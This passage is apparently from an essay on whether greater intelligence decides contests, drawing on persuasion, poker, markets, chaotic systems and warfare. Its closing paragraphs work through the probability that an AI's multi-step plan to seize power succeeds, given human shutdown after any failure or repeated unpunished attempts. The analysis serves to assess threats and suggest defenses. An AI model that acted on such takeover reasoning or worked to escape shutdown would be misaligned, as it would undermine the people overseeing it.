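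Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much in persuasion, and point out how hard it is to talk a dog out of a bone. But choice matters in persuasion too, because a fraudster does not have to persuade any particular person. If one target in 100 gives in, 10,000 attempts produce about 100 victims, even if nobody can predict who they will be. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion could therefore hold for a typical person even if a system that contacted millions did a lot of harm.

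Opponents can also choose whether to compete. Weak poker players can leave the table, and a bookmaker can refuse a customer who wins too much. The ability to choose contests therefore helps a competitor most when others have not yet noticed its strength.

### Changing the contest

One LessWrong commenter on the AI Impacts essay argues that intelligence consists of making intended results more likely, and that prediction is only one way to do this. The commenter notes that people cope with the weather mainly by preparing for whatever comes. An expert pinball player similarly tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it, away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

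Sometimes a small, well-chosen action makes a chaotic system predictable. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, which can swing chaotically but can be held upright by shaking it rapidly. Virtu does something comparable in finance when it offsets its positions instead of forecasting prices.

Other commenters in the same discussion doubt that a chaotic system can be controlled much further than it can be predicted. To steer one, a controller has to know how it will respond, keep measuring it and keep correcting it. If the controller loses contact, the system soon drifts away from the plan. One commenter concludes from this that a person under an AI's influence might recover by spending some time in nature.

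People are also harder to steer than pendulums because they can resist. A commenter suggests that a weaker agent could base its decisions on high-quality random numbers that the stronger one can't influence. This works in rock paper scissors, where random play breaks even on average against any opponent. But the protection depends on the rules, and a stronger competitor who could add a fourth move that beat the other three would win every round.

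The weaker side can also change the contest, as the Monte Carlo casino did to stop Jagger and as exchanges could do to end most races between fast traders. In both cases, authority over the rules matters more than skill at the game. A far more intelligent competitor might seek that authority, but the people who hold it have good reason to keep it.

### Where poker and markets are poor guides

Poker leaves out some of the advantages of intelligence. The rules fix the cards, the legal moves and usually the stakes, so a better player can't gather more information about the deck, form an alliance or invent a new move. Much of the skill in war, business and politics is in doing these things.

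Poker also makes AI look stronger than it would be in politics or war. A program can play millions of practice hands under exactly the rules of the real match, but nobody can rerun an election or an invasion to learn from it. Barak and Edelman stress this difference for AlphaZero, which learned by playing games that it could restart at will. Readers of Alexander's draft raised a similar objection to his comparison with chess. He replied that the objection concerns how hard it is to build a superhuman forecaster, whereas his comparison concerns how far humans are from the limit. The distinction is fair, but chess involves no hidden information or chance, so humans' distance from perfect chess is weak evidence of their distance from perfect forecasting.

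In financial markets, success attracts imitators. Rivals hire a successful trader's staff or buy the same AI model, and the profit shrinks, which limits how much other traders lose to any one firm. This protection may be weaker outside financial markets. A company with a patent can legally stop rivals from copying its invention, and an army that wins a decisive battle may leave no rival able to copy it. By contrast, a trader who takes another's money doesn't normally gain the power to keep that person from trading again.

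### One decisive contest

War is also the clearest case of a contest that may happen only once. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their prediction about forecasting is not a reason to feel reassured about war.

Suppose the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning each encounter. If one encounter decides everything, the weaker side wins 40% of the time. In a best-of-101 series, the stronger side needs 51 wins and can expect about 61, with a standard deviation of about five, so the weaker side wins the series only about 2% of the time.

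| Contest | Stronger side wins | Weaker side wins |
|---|---|---|
| One encounter | 60% | 40% |
| Best of 7 | 71% | 29% |
| Best of 21 | 83% | 17% |
| Best of 101 | 98% | 2% |

Noise helps the weaker side most when a single encounter decides the outcome. A weaker side that must fight should therefore prefer one gamble to a long series of small engagements, while a stronger side should prefer the series or wait until its advantage has grown. Each side may try to force its preferred kind of contest on the other.

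The 98% figure holds only if the encounters are independent. Suppose nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon will work. Its owner has a 70% chance of winning each encounter if it works and a 50% chance if it doesn't. If the two cases are equally likely, the owner has a 60% chance of winning any one encounter, but only about a 75% chance of winning the best-of-101 series. Repetition averages out the luck in individual encounters, but not the uncertainty about the weapon, because it either works in all of them or in none.

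A series of contests favours the stronger side only if that side can recover from a loss. An AI's plan to seize power might have ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and people might shut the AI down after any failure. The plan would then have about a 60% chance of working (0.95¹⁰). This noise limits even a very able planner, which would need a 99.5% chance of success at every step to raise the total to 95%.

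If the rule is reversed, so that the AI loses nothing when an attempt fails and needs to succeed only once, then even a 10% chance per attempt gives it about a 90% chance of succeeding within 22 independent attempts. The defenders can improve their odds by penalizing failed attempts, or by learning from each one so that the next is less likely to work.
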